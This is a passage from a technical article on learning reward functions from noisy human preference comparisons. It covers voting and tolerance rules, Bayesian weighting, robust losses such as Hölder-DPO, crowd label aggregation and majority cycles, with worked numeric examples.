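| 0.35 | 1/2 | 8 | 113 | 904 |
| 0.40 | 2/3 | 13 | 70 | 910 |
| 0.45 | 5/6 | 29 | 51 | 1,479 |

The totals are rough, since Hoeffding's bound is conservative and wrong candidates sometimes survive a batch by luck, but the best γ should still lie well above the error rate and well below one half. Overestimating γ also seems safer than underestimating it, because raising it from 0.35 to 0.40 adds almost no answers, while lowering it to 0.25 nearly triples the number.

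The error rate matters more than the exact choice of γ. The highest error rate that Shah and colleagues found for direct comparisons was 40%. At that rate, the same calculation with γ = 0.45 gives about 8,100 answers, nine times as many as at 20%, because the number of answers needed to tell two candidates apart grows with 1/(1 − 2p)². Few people will answer even 900 questions about a robot. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats sparse and noisy labels from each user as one of the main obstacles to fitting robots to individual people.

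The designer also has to estimate p without knowing the true reward, and one way is to ask some questions twice. If errors are independent, the two answers conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), so conflicts in 32% of repeated questions suggest an error rate of 20%. The estimate misses any error that the person makes both times, so it is better treated as a lower limit.

### Close pairs and false answers

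Xie and colleagues say false answers can come from ordinary mistakes, malicious interference, or trouble telling apart two behaviours that look similar or seem equally bad. Their simulated user flipped answers at random, so a close pair was as likely to get a false answer as an easy one. Real people probably give more false answers on close pairs, which a learner tends to choose when it looks for disagreement among the remaining candidates.

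The University of Washington's *Lecture 15*, on active learning, assigns each question a number μ between −1 and 1. The chance of a positive answer is (1 + μ)/2, so the error rate is (1 − |μ|)/2. This rate is zero when μ is 1 or −1 and approaches one half as μ approaches zero.

In the delivery robot example, the error rate can rise as the learner improves. Suppose the person's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the true weight vector has length 3 and every difference arrow has length 1. If the queries point in random directions, about 16% of the answers are false. Once the learner has narrowed the candidates to within 18° of the true reward, it asks only questions whose boundaries fall inside that arc, and about 39% of the answers are false. Within 5°, about 47% are false.

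By then, every remaining candidate agrees with roughly half of the answers. At γ = 0.3, a candidate must agree with 70%, so a large batch usually empties the set. The learner could raise γ over time, but above 0.47 the rule removes almost nothing. A sensible response is to stop asking, since the remaining candidates differ only on pairs that the person finds almost equally good. The learner could also require a minimum difference in predicted reward, or ask about larger differences in behaviour, which lengthens the arrows.

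This example depends on the Bradley–Terry model and doesn't apply to slips such as pressing the wrong key. The effect may also be weaker for HSBC, because 16 large networks can disagree about a pair that the person finds easy. Xie and colleagues' tests can't measure the effect because their error rate was constant.

### Errors that more answers don't fix

In *Robust Best Point Selection under Unreliable User Feedback*, Chen and Wong distinguish random errors from persistent ones. Asking the same question again can reveal a random error, and random errors eventually average out as long as each answer is more likely to be true than false. Persistent errors recur. For example, someone who misunderstands a question will probably misunderstand it again.

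Short-sighted judgement is one source of persistent errors. Suppose a person remembers the end of a clip better than the beginning, so that each time step counts 10% less than the one after it. In a 50-step clip, the length Xie and colleagues used for Cartpole and Walker, the last ten steps then carry 65% of the weight. A robot that knocks something over early and finishes neatly will keep winning comparisons it should lose.

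A person may also overlook a feature completely. Suppose the delivery robot's true reward is at 60°, as in the first example, but the user watches only the robot's speed. Every answer then agrees with the candidate at 0°. That candidate and the true reward predict different answers to a third of queries in random directions, and the user answers all of those queries falsely. In a large batch, the rule removes the true reward if γ is below 1/3. With a higher γ, it keeps both, but the candidate at 0° always has more votes. If the learner then asks only questions on which the two disagree, every answer is false, and the rule removes the true reward at any useful setting of γ.

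No way of counting can fix this, because the answers are exactly those of a person who really does care only about speed. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, examines the general problem by adding two quantities to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of choosing A = η + β · Δ

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. Δ is A's reward minus B's, as the person would judge them after careful thought. β measures how much attention the person gives that difference, and η is a pull toward one option for other reasons, such as its position on the screen.

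A question can be hard because the two behaviours are close in value or because the important difference is hard to notice. With full attention (β = 1), a person chooses A 55% of the time when its value is 0.2 higher than B's. With little attention (β = 0.1), the person chooses A at the same rate when its value is 2 higher. A learner that sees only the answers can't tell these cases apart, although a mistake in the second case matters ten times as much. If the person also has a bias of η = −0.5 toward B, they choose A only 43% of the time, and more answers to that question make the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion.

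Xing proves that comparisons alone generally can't separate reward, attention and default tendencies, whatever method the learner uses. Even without misleading default tendencies, the learner needs more answers when attention is low. At attention β, telling a lead of δ from an equal deficit takes on the order of 1/(β²δ²) answers, so halving the attention quadruples the number.

Two datasets from real people suggest that attention is uneven in practice. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two language models, Xing found patterns that no single reward function can reproduce and that were too large to be sampling noise. Uneven attention could cause these patterns, but so could mixing the votes of people with different tastes. The second dataset, in which people compared things by eye, gives more direct evidence. Sensitivity to differences varied sixfold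 between participants, and where they looked shifted their choices. If the most sensitive participant errs 5% of the time on a pair, the Bradley–Terry model implies that a participant with one-sixth the sensitivity errs about 38% of the time, so a single value of γ is unlikely to suit both.

Response times in that dataset also carried information, missing from the answers, about the size of the difference. A learner could perhaps use slow answers to recognise near-ties, but it would still have no direct way to detect a feature that the person never noticed.

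A robot can try to prevent such errors by telling the user what to look at. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from demonstrations in which a person attends to some features and neglects others. In the paper's example, a user teaches a robot arm to carry coffee but pays little attention to how close the cup comes to a person. The program identifies the neglected features from the demonstrations, discards what it had inferred about them, and asks about pairs that differ in them. It also tells the user which features it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on those.

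In simulation, resetting the program's beliefs about neglected features improved on standard active preference learning by up to 30.8% when there were few queries. The simulated users followed the explanations perfectly and, when they got none, paid equal attention to every feature, so the simulation can't show whether people overlook features when they answer or whether explanations help. In Merker and colleagues' user study, the reset and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective. The approach still requires the neglected feature to be in the program's list.

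### Comparing candidates with the best one

In their slides, Xie and colleagues call their rule "Error Agnostic", but the designer still has to choose γ. In learning theory, agnostic methods assume less, since they allow every candidate to disagree with some answers and don't require a limit on how many.

The starting point is an algorithm by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, described in lecture notes from the University of Washington. Like batch cutting, it queries only examples on which the remaining candidates disagree, but in its original form it uses the strict rule. Agnostic active learning chooses questions the same way but compares each candidate's errors with those of the best candidate. In a 2007 paper on the disagreement coefficient, Hanneke analysed how many answers this setting requires.

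Let e(θ) be the share of answers with which candidate θ disagrees, and let e_min be the lowest share for any candidate. The learner keeps θ if

e(θ) ≤ e_min + 2s, where s = √(ln(2M/δ) / 2N)

Here M is the number of candidates and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's observed share is within s of its long-run average. If false answers are random and less common than true ones, the true reward has the lowest long-run average. Chance can then raise its observed share by at most s and lower the leader's by at most s, so the true reward is at most 2s behind the leader and stays in the set. The learner doesn't need to know the error rate.

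The price is a wide margin when there are few answers. With the robot's twelve candidates and δ = 0.05:

| Answers N | Margin 2s | Candidates that usually remain if 20% of answers are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | all twelve |
| 100 | 0.35 | those within 90° of the true reward |
| 1,200 | 0.10 | the true reward and perhaps its two neighbours |

A batch of ten answers removes no candidates, because a candidate can trail the leader by at most ten votes, which is too few for the rule to remove it. After 1,200 random queries, the rule does about as well as a pooled vote with γ = 0.3, which had the advantage of a well-chosen limit. Guaranteeing that only the true reward remains would take about 4,900 answers, compared with four when every answer is true and the learner chooses each query well. Choosing queries by disagreement would take fewer than 4,900.

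The margin is much wider for large networks. The number of candidates M is then effectively infinite, so the formula has to use the VC dimension instead, and N must be much larger than that dimension before the rule removes any candidates. With HSBC's batches of ten, every network would be close enough to the leader to stay.

Better methods exist for simpler models. *Fast Rates in Pool-Based Batch Active Learning* describes a batch method for classification that adapts to the noise level without knowing it in advance. It chooses examples with G-optimal design, which is closely related to the D-optimal design that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use, and the number of times it retrains grows at most logarithmically with the size of the pool. Its error guarantee is the best possible for the total number of labels it requests, assuming the examples and their labels are independent draws from one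 fixed distribution.

An agnostic method finds the candidates that best match the answers, so it doesn't help with the user who watches only the robot's speed. The candidate at 0° matches all of that user's answers, and after enough answers the learner will discard the true reward.

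## Weighting votes by probability

The learner can also use Bayesian updating, keeping every candidate reward function but lowering the weight of those that disagree with the answers. Each candidate starts with a prior probability. When an answer arrives, the learner multiplies each candidate's probability by the likelihood, which is the chance that the person would give this answer if that candidate were the true reward. It then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives each candidate's posterior probability.

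### One error rate for every answer

Suppose each answer is false with the same chance ε, independently of the others. A candidate with V votes out of N then has the likelihood

(1 − ε)^V · ε^(N − V) = ε^N · ((1 − ε)/ε)^V

The factor ε^N is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in the rescaling, and the likelihood is proportional to ((1 − ε)/ε)^V. The vote count therefore contains all the information the answers give about a candidate, regardless of which answers it agreed with or how the learner divided them into batches.

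At ε = 0.2, each extra vote multiplies a candidate's weight by 4. With a flat prior, which gives all twelve directions the same starting probability, the five-answer example comes out like this:

| Votes | Candidates | Weight of each (4^V) | Posterior of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30° (true) | 256 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 0°, 60°, 150°, 270°, 300° | 64 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 90°, 120°, 180°, 240°, 330° | 16 | 2.4% |
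| 1 | 210° | 4 | 0.6% |

The weights add up to 660, so the true direction gets 256/660, or about 39%. The four-of-five rule left it as the only candidate because that rule relied on a guarantee that at most one answer was false. Without that guarantee, if errors are random, five answers are too few to rule out every other direction.

The weights still give a reasonable best guess. The weighted sum of the twelve arrows points at about 20.5°, within 10° of the true direction, whereas the six arrows left after the three-vote threshold averaged 0°.

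Changing ε changes the learner's confidence but not the ranking. The true direction gets 62% at ε = 0.1 and 24% at ε = 0.3, and it ranks first for any ε below one half.

The tolerant rule is also a Bayesian update, but with a different assumption about errors. If at most one of five answers can be false and the six possible patterns (no false answer, or one in any of five places) are equally likely, every candidate with four or five votes has a likelihood of 1/6, and every other candidate has zero.

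### Searching with weights

Weighting by a fixed error rate is an old idea in information theory. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces it to Horstein, who studied how to send a number over a channel that sometimes corrupts bits. The sender sees what the receiver got and always reports whether the number is above or below the receiver's current median.

*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* extends the method to arbitrary sets of candidates. The learner picks the query on which the weighted votes are most evenly split, then multiplies the weight of each candidate by 1 − β if it agrees with the answer and by β if it doesn't. The setting β only has to be higher than the real error rate α. For half-spaces and n candidates, a slightly randomised version of the method picks the wrong candidate after q queries with a probability of at most

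n · e^(−λq), where λ = ¼ · (1 − β(1 − α)/(1 − β) − α(1 − β)/β)

With twelve candidates and α = 0.2, the best setting is β = 1/3, and 110 queries guarantee the right direction with 95% probability. At β = 0.25 the same guarantee takes about 165 queries, and at β = 0.45 it takes about 217. As with γ, a moderate overestimate of the error rate is better than a value barely above it. The guarantee requires the learner to choose each query after seeing the previous answer, so it doesn't cover batches.

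If the designer has no good estimate of the error rate, the learner can treat it as another unknown with its own prior, as *Thompson Sampling Guided Stochastic Searching on the Line for Deceptive Environments* (2017) proposes. If the learner initially treats error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% as equally likely, the true direction in the five-answer example gets a probability of 36%, only slightly less than when the learner knows the rate is 20%.

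### Votes weighted by margin

The Bradley–Terry model allows some answers to be more reliable than others. If a candidate scores the preferred behaviour m higher than the other, the answer's likelihood is 1/(1 + exp(−m)), where m is negative if the candidate disagrees with the answer. A narrow disagreement therefore counts against the candidate much less than a wide one.

This is an advantage when people mostly make mistakes on close pairs. Late in learning, such mistakes could make a vote remove every candidate. In a Bradley–Terry learner, however, every remaining candidate gives the two possible answers nearly equal probability, so each answer changes the weights only slightly.

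The same feature is dangerous when someone presses the wrong key on an easy question. Take the candidates at 30° (the true reward) and 150°, and give both weight vectors a length of 4. They value clearance equally, but the first puts a weight of 3.46 on speed and the second puts −3.46 on it. The person answers six queries in which the routes differ only in speed:

| Answers | Difference in speed | Effect on the odds of 30° against 150° |
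|---|---|---|
| Five true | 0.1 each | multiplied by 1.41 each time, 5.7 in total |
| One false | 0.9 | divided by 22.6 |

The wrong candidate ends up four times as likely as the true one, although it has one vote and the true one has five. It would take nine true answers on the close pairs to cancel the false one. With a constant error rate of 20%, the same six answers favour the true reward by 4⁴, or 256 to 1.

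Christiano and colleagues limited the damage a false answer can do by treating 10% of answers as random picks. With this safeguard, no single answer can change the odds between two candidates by more than 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. In this example, the false answer favors the wrong candidate by about 10 to 1, and the five true answers together favor the right one by 4.7 to 1, so the wrong candidate is still ahead by about 2 to 1.

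### Likelihoods that limit the damage

When weights can take any value, the learner can't list the candidates, so it draws a sample from the posterior. Biyik and colleagues use an adaptive Metropolis algorithm. It takes random steps through the weight space, always accepts a step to a more probable weight vector, and sometimes accepts a step to a less probable one. To speed this up, they replace the Bradley–Terry likelihood with

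min(1, exp(I·w·ψ))

Here ψ is the difference φ(A) − φ(B), and I is +1 if the person chose A and −1 if they chose B. The exponent is therefore the candidate's lead m. A candidate that agrees with the answer gets the value 1, whatever its margin, and one that disagrees by 3 gets e⁻³, or about 0.05.

The upper bound stops candidates from gaining extra credit for large margins, but nothing limits the penalty for disagreeing. In the six-answer example, this formula gives the same odds as the Bradley–Terry model. It makes computation easier but offers little protection against a false answer on a clear-cut pair.

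Random errors do less harm when there are many answers and the model is flexible. If the person would choose A with probability P and each label is then flipped with probability η, a theorem in *ROPO* (2024) implies that the best-fitting model predicts

P + (1 − 2P)η

A preference of 95% becomes 77% when 20% of labels are flipped. Every prediction moves towards 50%, but none crosses it as long as the fraction of flipped labels, η, is below one half, so the ranking of the behaviours stays the same. With few answers, the errors don't average out as well, and a large network can memorise them.

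Robust losses try to reduce the influence of individual false answers during training. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, examine several variants of DPO, the method for training policies directly on preferences. In ordinary DPO, each answer pulls on the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + exp(g)), where g is the model's lead for the preferred response. This pull approaches its maximum when the model strongly disagrees. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that none of the five existing losses they study makes the pull fade to zero for extreme disagreements, a property that statisticians call redescending. Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, adds a factor that does this: the model's probability for the answer, raised to a power. With their usual power of 2, the effect is:

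| Model's lead for the preferred response | Pull in ordinary DPO | Pull with the extra factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.002 |

The soft votes in batch cutting fade in a similar way, with the same drawback for true answers that the model starts out contradicting.

Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a multilingual dialogue dataset and had GPT-4 judge the trained models' responses. On a model with 8 billion parameters, Hölder-DPO reached a win rate of 63.1%, compared with 58.0% for ordinary DPO and 60.6% for the best of the other robust losses. Hölder-DPO can also estimate the share of false labels and flag the labels that are likely false. It estimated that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's widely used HH dataset were false, and removing the flagged labels improved every method they tried. Ordinary DPO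 trained on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the uncleaned data.

The theory assumes that a correct model would assign very low probability to flipped answers. This holds for clear-cut pairs but not for near ties. In one of their main tests, on film reviews, the researchers removed close pairs before flipping any labels, which made the assumption easier to satisfy.

### Unlucky batches and hostile answers

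Weights make it easy to recover from a false answer. When the first answer in the five-answer example is false, the candidate at 0° has five votes and the true reward, at 30°, has four. Requiring unanimity would permanently remove the true reward. With weights at ε = 0.2, the wrong candidate has a posterior of 57% and the true reward has 14%. One true answer to a query that separates them makes them equally probable, and a second makes the true reward four times as probable as the wrong candidate.

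An unlucky batch is likewise only a temporary setback. If 20% of answers are false at random, then over 20 queries on which the true reward and a rival disagree, the true reward gains 12 more votes than the rival on average, which corresponds to odds of about 17 million to one in its favor. A hard cut on batches of ten at γ = 0.2 would have about a one-in-three chance of discarding the true reward in each batch. A pooled vote recalculated from stored answers can also recover, but it still needs a threshold.

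Hard cuts work better when the errors all favour the same wrong candidate. Suppose every batch of ten contains two false answers, and a rival differs from the true reward on exactly those two queries. The rival gets ten votes in each batch and the true reward gets eight. The tolerant rule at γ = 0.2 keeps both, no matter how many batches follow. With weights at ε = 0.2, the odds favour the rival by 16 to 1 after one batch and by about a trillion to one after ten.

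The weighted learner had the right error rate but still gave nearly all the probability to the wrong reward, because it assumed that errors were independent. The learner using cuts can't identify the right candidate either, but it keeps both and can report that the question is open. Xie and colleagues count it as an advantage that their rule assumes nothing about how false answers are distributed, though it does assume a limit on their number, which weighting doesn't require.

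### Weights for neural networks

A neural network can learn from a Bradley–Terry likelihood by ordinary training, without the smoothing and filtering that batch cutting needs. But ordinary training finds only one good network, whereas a full posterior describes all the plausible ones. Even a simple Gaussian posterior over 134,000 weights needs a table of about 18 billion numbers to record how the weights vary together. Recent methods avoid this table by tracking uncertainty in only part of the network or by having a network predict the uncertainty.

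In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) describe the network with 200 numbers, which give its position along the directions in which its weights varied most during initial training on a small set of answers. They keep a Gaussian posterior over these numbers and update it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, which replaces the Bradley–Terry curve with a straight-line approximation. Each update uses only the newest answer, so the learner doesn't have to retrain on the old ones.

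They tested this on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 queries and 12 runs per task. The method predicted held-out preferences as well as or better than four alternatives, including ensembles and random sampling of the last layer's weights. It ran about 5 times as fast as the ensemble and more than 40 times as fast as the last-layer sampling. It also did well when every method used random queries, so the gain doesn't come only from choosing better queries. However, robots performed about equally well whichever method had produced the rewards they were trained on.

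The simulated answers came from the Bradley–Terry model itself, so the learner's assumption about errors was correct by design. A single Gaussian also has only one peak, so it can't represent a posterior with several separate groups of plausible candidates, as in the five-answer example.

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) track uncertainty only in the last layer of a language model's reward model, which has about 512 weights. They train the model as usual and then use the Laplace approximation, which estimates uncertainty from how sharply the loss rises as the last layer's weights move away from their trained values. A steeper rise means that the answers leave less uncertainty about a weight.

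The learner uses the uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. It takes the best response according to a random draw from the posterior and pairs it with a rival. A setting α determines whether it prefers a rival that also scores well (α = 1) or one whose chance of winning is most uncertain (α = 0). The model updates once every 200 queries, so these are large batches. The standard method in the comparison picks two responses at random. The table gives the share of unseen preferences that each reward model predicted correctly:

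| Training queries | Runs | Standard method | Bayesian, α = 0 | Bayesian, α = 0.5 | Bayesian, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 3 | 56.1% | 59.6% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| 3,500 | 1 | 54.9% | 58.7% | 61.6% | 63.5% |

The Bayesian version did better at every setting, but random guessing would score 50%. The standard method also did worse with more data, which suggests the single longer run is noisy. The experiment also doesn't establish whether the weights themselves helped, because the two methods used different questions. A reward model served as the annotator, and the researchers added no false answers.

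Their other experiment shows the computational benefit more clearly. On a ten-dimensional test function, a Gaussian process, the traditional Bayesian model for such problems, ran out of memory after 650 queries, while the last-layer method completed all 4,000.

### When the error model is wrong

In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the assumed error rate is too low. Their method trains a network to predict the mean and variance of each action's reward, and it can combine comparisons with demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. On small grid worlds, it ran in under 5 seconds, compared with about 155 seconds for a standard sampling method.

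In the test, simulated people answered comparisons more randomly than the learner assumed. Scores are on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is close to the best possible, averaged over ten runs:

| Feedback | Grid with a cliff: right noise level | Wrong noise level | Grid with sparse reward: right noise level | Wrong noise level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 59 | 47 | 80 | 20 |
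| All four types | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 |

Performance on the second grid collapsed when the learner had only comparisons. The other kinds of feedback made up most of the loss, but not when the demonstrations were the noisy part. The answers were noisier and the learner didn't know it, so some of the loss would have occurred even with the right model of the noise.

A more detailed model can also correct errors that counting votes cannot. Merker and colleagues give each feature in each query a separate number for how much it influences the person's answer. If the learner has information that the user was watching only the delivery robot's speed, it can set the number for clearance to zero. The candidates at 0° and 60° then predict the same choices, and the true reward no longer loses to the one that ignores people. This information has to come from somewhere other than the answers, such as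 the learner's instructions to the user.

No error model helps if the candidate set doesn't contain the true reward. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), noise increased the number of queries needed and gave well-chosen queries a larger advantage over random ones. However, the gains levelled off at the limit of what the reward model could represent.

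*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* describes a safeguard against both problems. The learner spends a third of its queries on the weighted search, which produces one candidate, and a third on random queries, from which it takes the candidate with the most votes. It spends the last third on pairs where the two candidates disagree, and a plain vote count determines which candidate agrees with more of the answers and is kept. With K queries, the expected error rate of the final choice is at most √(3/K) above that of the better candidate, or 5 percentage points for 1,200 queries. This bound holds even if the weights were wrong.

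## Combining answers from several people

When several people answer the same preference query, the learner can train on the majority label, which is the answer most of them gave. This is a vote among people about one query, not a candidate's vote count across a batch. If the people share a reward function but sometimes answer incorrectly, majority labels correct some of their mistakes. If they want different things, the majority labels can contradict one another even when everyone answers truthfully.

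### How reliable a majority is

Suppose three people share a reward function and each gives the true answer 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

With five people, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. The general result is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If everyone in an odd-sized group has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching 100% reliability.

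When each person is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse. In Xing's example, an inattentive person biased toward one side of the screen has a 43% chance of choosing the better option. A majority of three such people is right 40% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 8% of the time.

The theorem also fails when people make the same mistakes. Suppose that in one query out of ten the camera angle hides a collision, so everyone answers falsely. On the other queries each person is right 8/9 of the time, independently, so each is still right 80% of the time overall:

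| People | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one query in ten misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 90.0% |

No number of people can push the last column above 90%. Showing the same behaviour from another angle might.

### Fifteen questions once or five questions three times

If the designer can afford 15 answers, asking several people the same question means asking fewer questions. Mutual information gives one way to compare the options. The table assumes that each answer is right 80% of the time and that every query splits the candidates evenly, and it gives the most that the answers can reveal:

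| Use of 15 answers | Information, at most |
|---|---|
| 15 queries, one answer each | 4.17 bits |
| 5 queries, three answers each, all answers kept | 2.97 bits |
| 5 queries, three answers each, majority labels only | 2.59 bits |
| 1 query, fifteen answers, majority label only | 0.96 bits |

Asking new questions works much better than asking several people the same one. Identifying one of the delivery robot's twelve directions takes 3.58 bits, more than five queries can supply at this error rate. Majority labels also discard information in the separate answers, since a 3–0 result is right 98.5% of the time and a 2–1 result only 80%, no better than a single answer.

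A learner that removes candidates by voting gains much less from new questions. For a reward with two features and queries in random directions, a batch of 15 single answers that allows up to five false answers keeps the true reward 93.9% of the time and leaves about 30% of the wrong directions. A batch of five majority labels that allows one false label keeps it 91.3% of the time and also leaves about 30%.

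Repetition is clearly better under the strict rule, because all five majority labels are right 58% of the time, while all fifteen single answers are right only 3.5% of the time. Repeating questions suits a learner that can't handle false answers, or a robot for which producing new behaviour is harder than finding another person to judge existing behaviour.

### Using the size of the majority

A majority label records which behaviour won but not by how much. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) also uses the margin. Its algorithm, ZPG, improves a policy without learning a reward function. ZPG makes a small random change to the policy's weights, runs the old and new versions, and shows each pair of behaviours to M people.

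If 8 of 10 people prefer the new version's behaviour, the preference rate is 0.8, and the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward lead of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If only 6 of 10 prefer it, the lead is 0.41, although the majority label is the same. ZPG averages the estimated leads over N pairs and moves the weights along the random change in proportion to that average. A unanimous vote would imply an infinite lead, so the algorithm caps the preference rate just below 1.

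This conversion requires knowing the link function, the rule that turns a reward difference into a probability of choosing the better behaviour. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, remove that requirement by using only the direction of the result. Each round of Sign-SZPO goes as follows:

1. The program makes a small random change to the policy's weights.
2. It runs the old and new policies to produce N pairs of groups, with D behaviours in each group.
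3. It asks once about each pair which group is better on average.
4. If most of the N answers favour the new policy, it moves the weights in the direction of the change. If most favour the old one, it moves them the opposite way.

The majority in step 4 comes from N different pairs, each judged once, so it evens out both false answers and lucky or unlucky runs of the two policies. Zhang and Ying suggest also having several people vote on each pair in step 3 to get more reliable answers.

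Comparing groups of clips matters because a policy can win most single comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose the old policy always earns 0, while the new one earns 1 in nine runs out of ten and −20 in the tenth. The new policy wins 90% of single comparisons, but its average reward is −1.1. Comparing large groups would reveal this lower average, although people may struggle to judge the average of many clips.

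Zhang and Ying prove that the policy approaches a point where small changes no longer help, though how close it gets is limited by how well people can tell similar policies apart. The voting term in their error bound is inversely proportional to the fourth root of N, so halving it requires 16 times as many comparisons.

Their main experiments test whether using only the direction protects against a wrong link function. They don't test the vote, because both N and D are set to 1. Simulated users first followed the Bradley–Terry model and then a rule in which the choice probability rises linearly. On a simulated running robot, ZPG's final score fell from 1,734 to 1,346 with the second rule, while Sign-SZPO's fell from 1,589 to 1,542. A hopping robot showed the same pattern with smaller drops.

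### Giving reliable people more weight

A simple majority vote gives everyone equal weight, so it can be less accurate than the best judge alone. If three people have error rates of 10%, 40% and 40%, their majority is right 79% of the time, while the best of them alone is right 90%.

People's reliability is usually unknown, but the learner can estimate it from how often they agree with one another. Two careful people agree with each other more often than either agrees with a careless one. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) uses the spectral meta-learner, a 2014 method that measures how strongly each pair of people's answers vary together. The leading eigenvector of the resulting table gives each person a weight, and the sign of the weighted sum of answers decides the label. The method assumes independent errors, so it could overestimate the reliability of people who agree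 because they share a bias.

Chhan and colleagues simulated users with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, close to the range an earlier study found in people. For a walking robot, they drew 100 random crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 users. The weighted vote made fewer errors than the plain majority in about 90% of the crowds, but the difference was usually no more than 4 percentage points. The advantage grew as users' error rates varied more. In nearly all crowds, the weighted vote also beat the best single member.

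The researchers then trained robots on labels from two crowds of 15. In the crowd where weighting reduced label errors by about 4 points, it led to better behaviour on all three tasks. In the other crowd, where the two kinds of vote had similar error rates, the robots' scores were closer. These averages leave out the two best and two worst of ten runs. Every user had to answer every query, so each label required 15 answers, and the researchers didn't compare this with asking 15 times as many questions.

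### Telling mistakes from different tastes

Suppose six out of ten people choose A over B. All ten may find the pair hard to judge, or they may belong to two groups with firm, opposite preferences. Asking the same people again can help show which explanation is right. If each person has a 60% chance of choosing A every time, they repeat their answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while people with firm preferences repeat it nearly every time.

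A learner that records who gave each answer can also detect differences in taste by comparing people's answers across questions. In another simulation by Chhan and colleagues, 11 users wanted a hopping robot to move forward quickly and 4 wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the spectral weights separated the two groups. Later the robot learned to do both at once, so the groups stopped disagreeing about its behaviour and the weights no longer separated them. A learner can therefore miss a minority until it has to choose between the groups' wishes.

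With 150 users split into groups of 110 and 40, the program identified both groups early in training without being given the number of groups. When it combined the answers separately within each group, about 1% of the minority's labels were wrong and none of the majority's were.

Differences in what people want may also make query selection less useful. When Zhou and Biyik used preference labels from a real crowd, none of the methods they tested predicted the labels well, and none did better with selected queries than with random ones. They suspect that people in the crowd wanted different things. One person's answer to even a well-chosen query doesn't show what the rest of such a crowd wants.

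### When majorities contradict one another

Suppose three people rank three behaviours as follows, and all answer truthfully:

- The first person prefers A to B to C.
- The second prefers B to C to A.
- The third prefers C to A to B.

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can fit all three majorities, because it would need R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A). This pattern of preferences is called a majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle. If three people chose their rankings at random, a cycle would appear about 6% of the time (12 of the 216 combinations).

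Suppose the learner treats the three majority labels as a batch and counts votes for each possible ranking:

| Ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A | Vote count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, B, C (first person)** | 1 | 1 | 0 | **2** |
| **B, C, A (second person)** | 0 | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| **C, A, B (third person)** | 1 | 0 | 1 | **2** |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

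Unanimity removes every ranking, while a two-of-three rule keeps exactly the three people's own rankings. (The table leaves out rankings with ties.) The learner would normally treat these three rankings as guesses about one person who gave one false answer. Here nobody answered falsely, and more answers from the same people won't narrow the three rankings to one.

Averaging the surviving weight vectors doesn't help either. With two features, the three people's vectors can point 120° apart and cancel out, leaving the robot with no preference.

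In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) break cycles by dropping some majority preferences, but never a unanimous one. Dropping "C over A" from the example leaves the first person's ranking, A, B, C. All three majority preferences have equal support, so the choice of which to drop is arbitrary.

### The highest vote count and the Kemeny rule

The learner could instead score each ranking by how many of the individual answers agree with it. If everyone compares every pair once, the total number of answers is fixed, so the ranking with the most agreements also has the fewest disagreements. Choosing that ranking is the Kemeny rule from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences. In the cycle, each person's own ranking agrees with five of the nine answers and every other ranking agrees with four, so the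 Kemeny rule produces a three-way tie.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies a version of the Kemeny rule limited to rankings that a linear reward can produce. This linear Kemeny rule agrees with the majority on every pair whenever some linear reward does. If it produces the same ranking for two separate groups, it also produces that ranking for the combined group.

However, the linear rule can rank B above A even when everyone prefers A to B. The rule can produce only some rankings, and one that gets a unanimous pair wrong can agree with more answers about other pairs. The rule can also fail to put a behaviour first when more than half of the people rank it first.

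### Pooled answers and the Borda count

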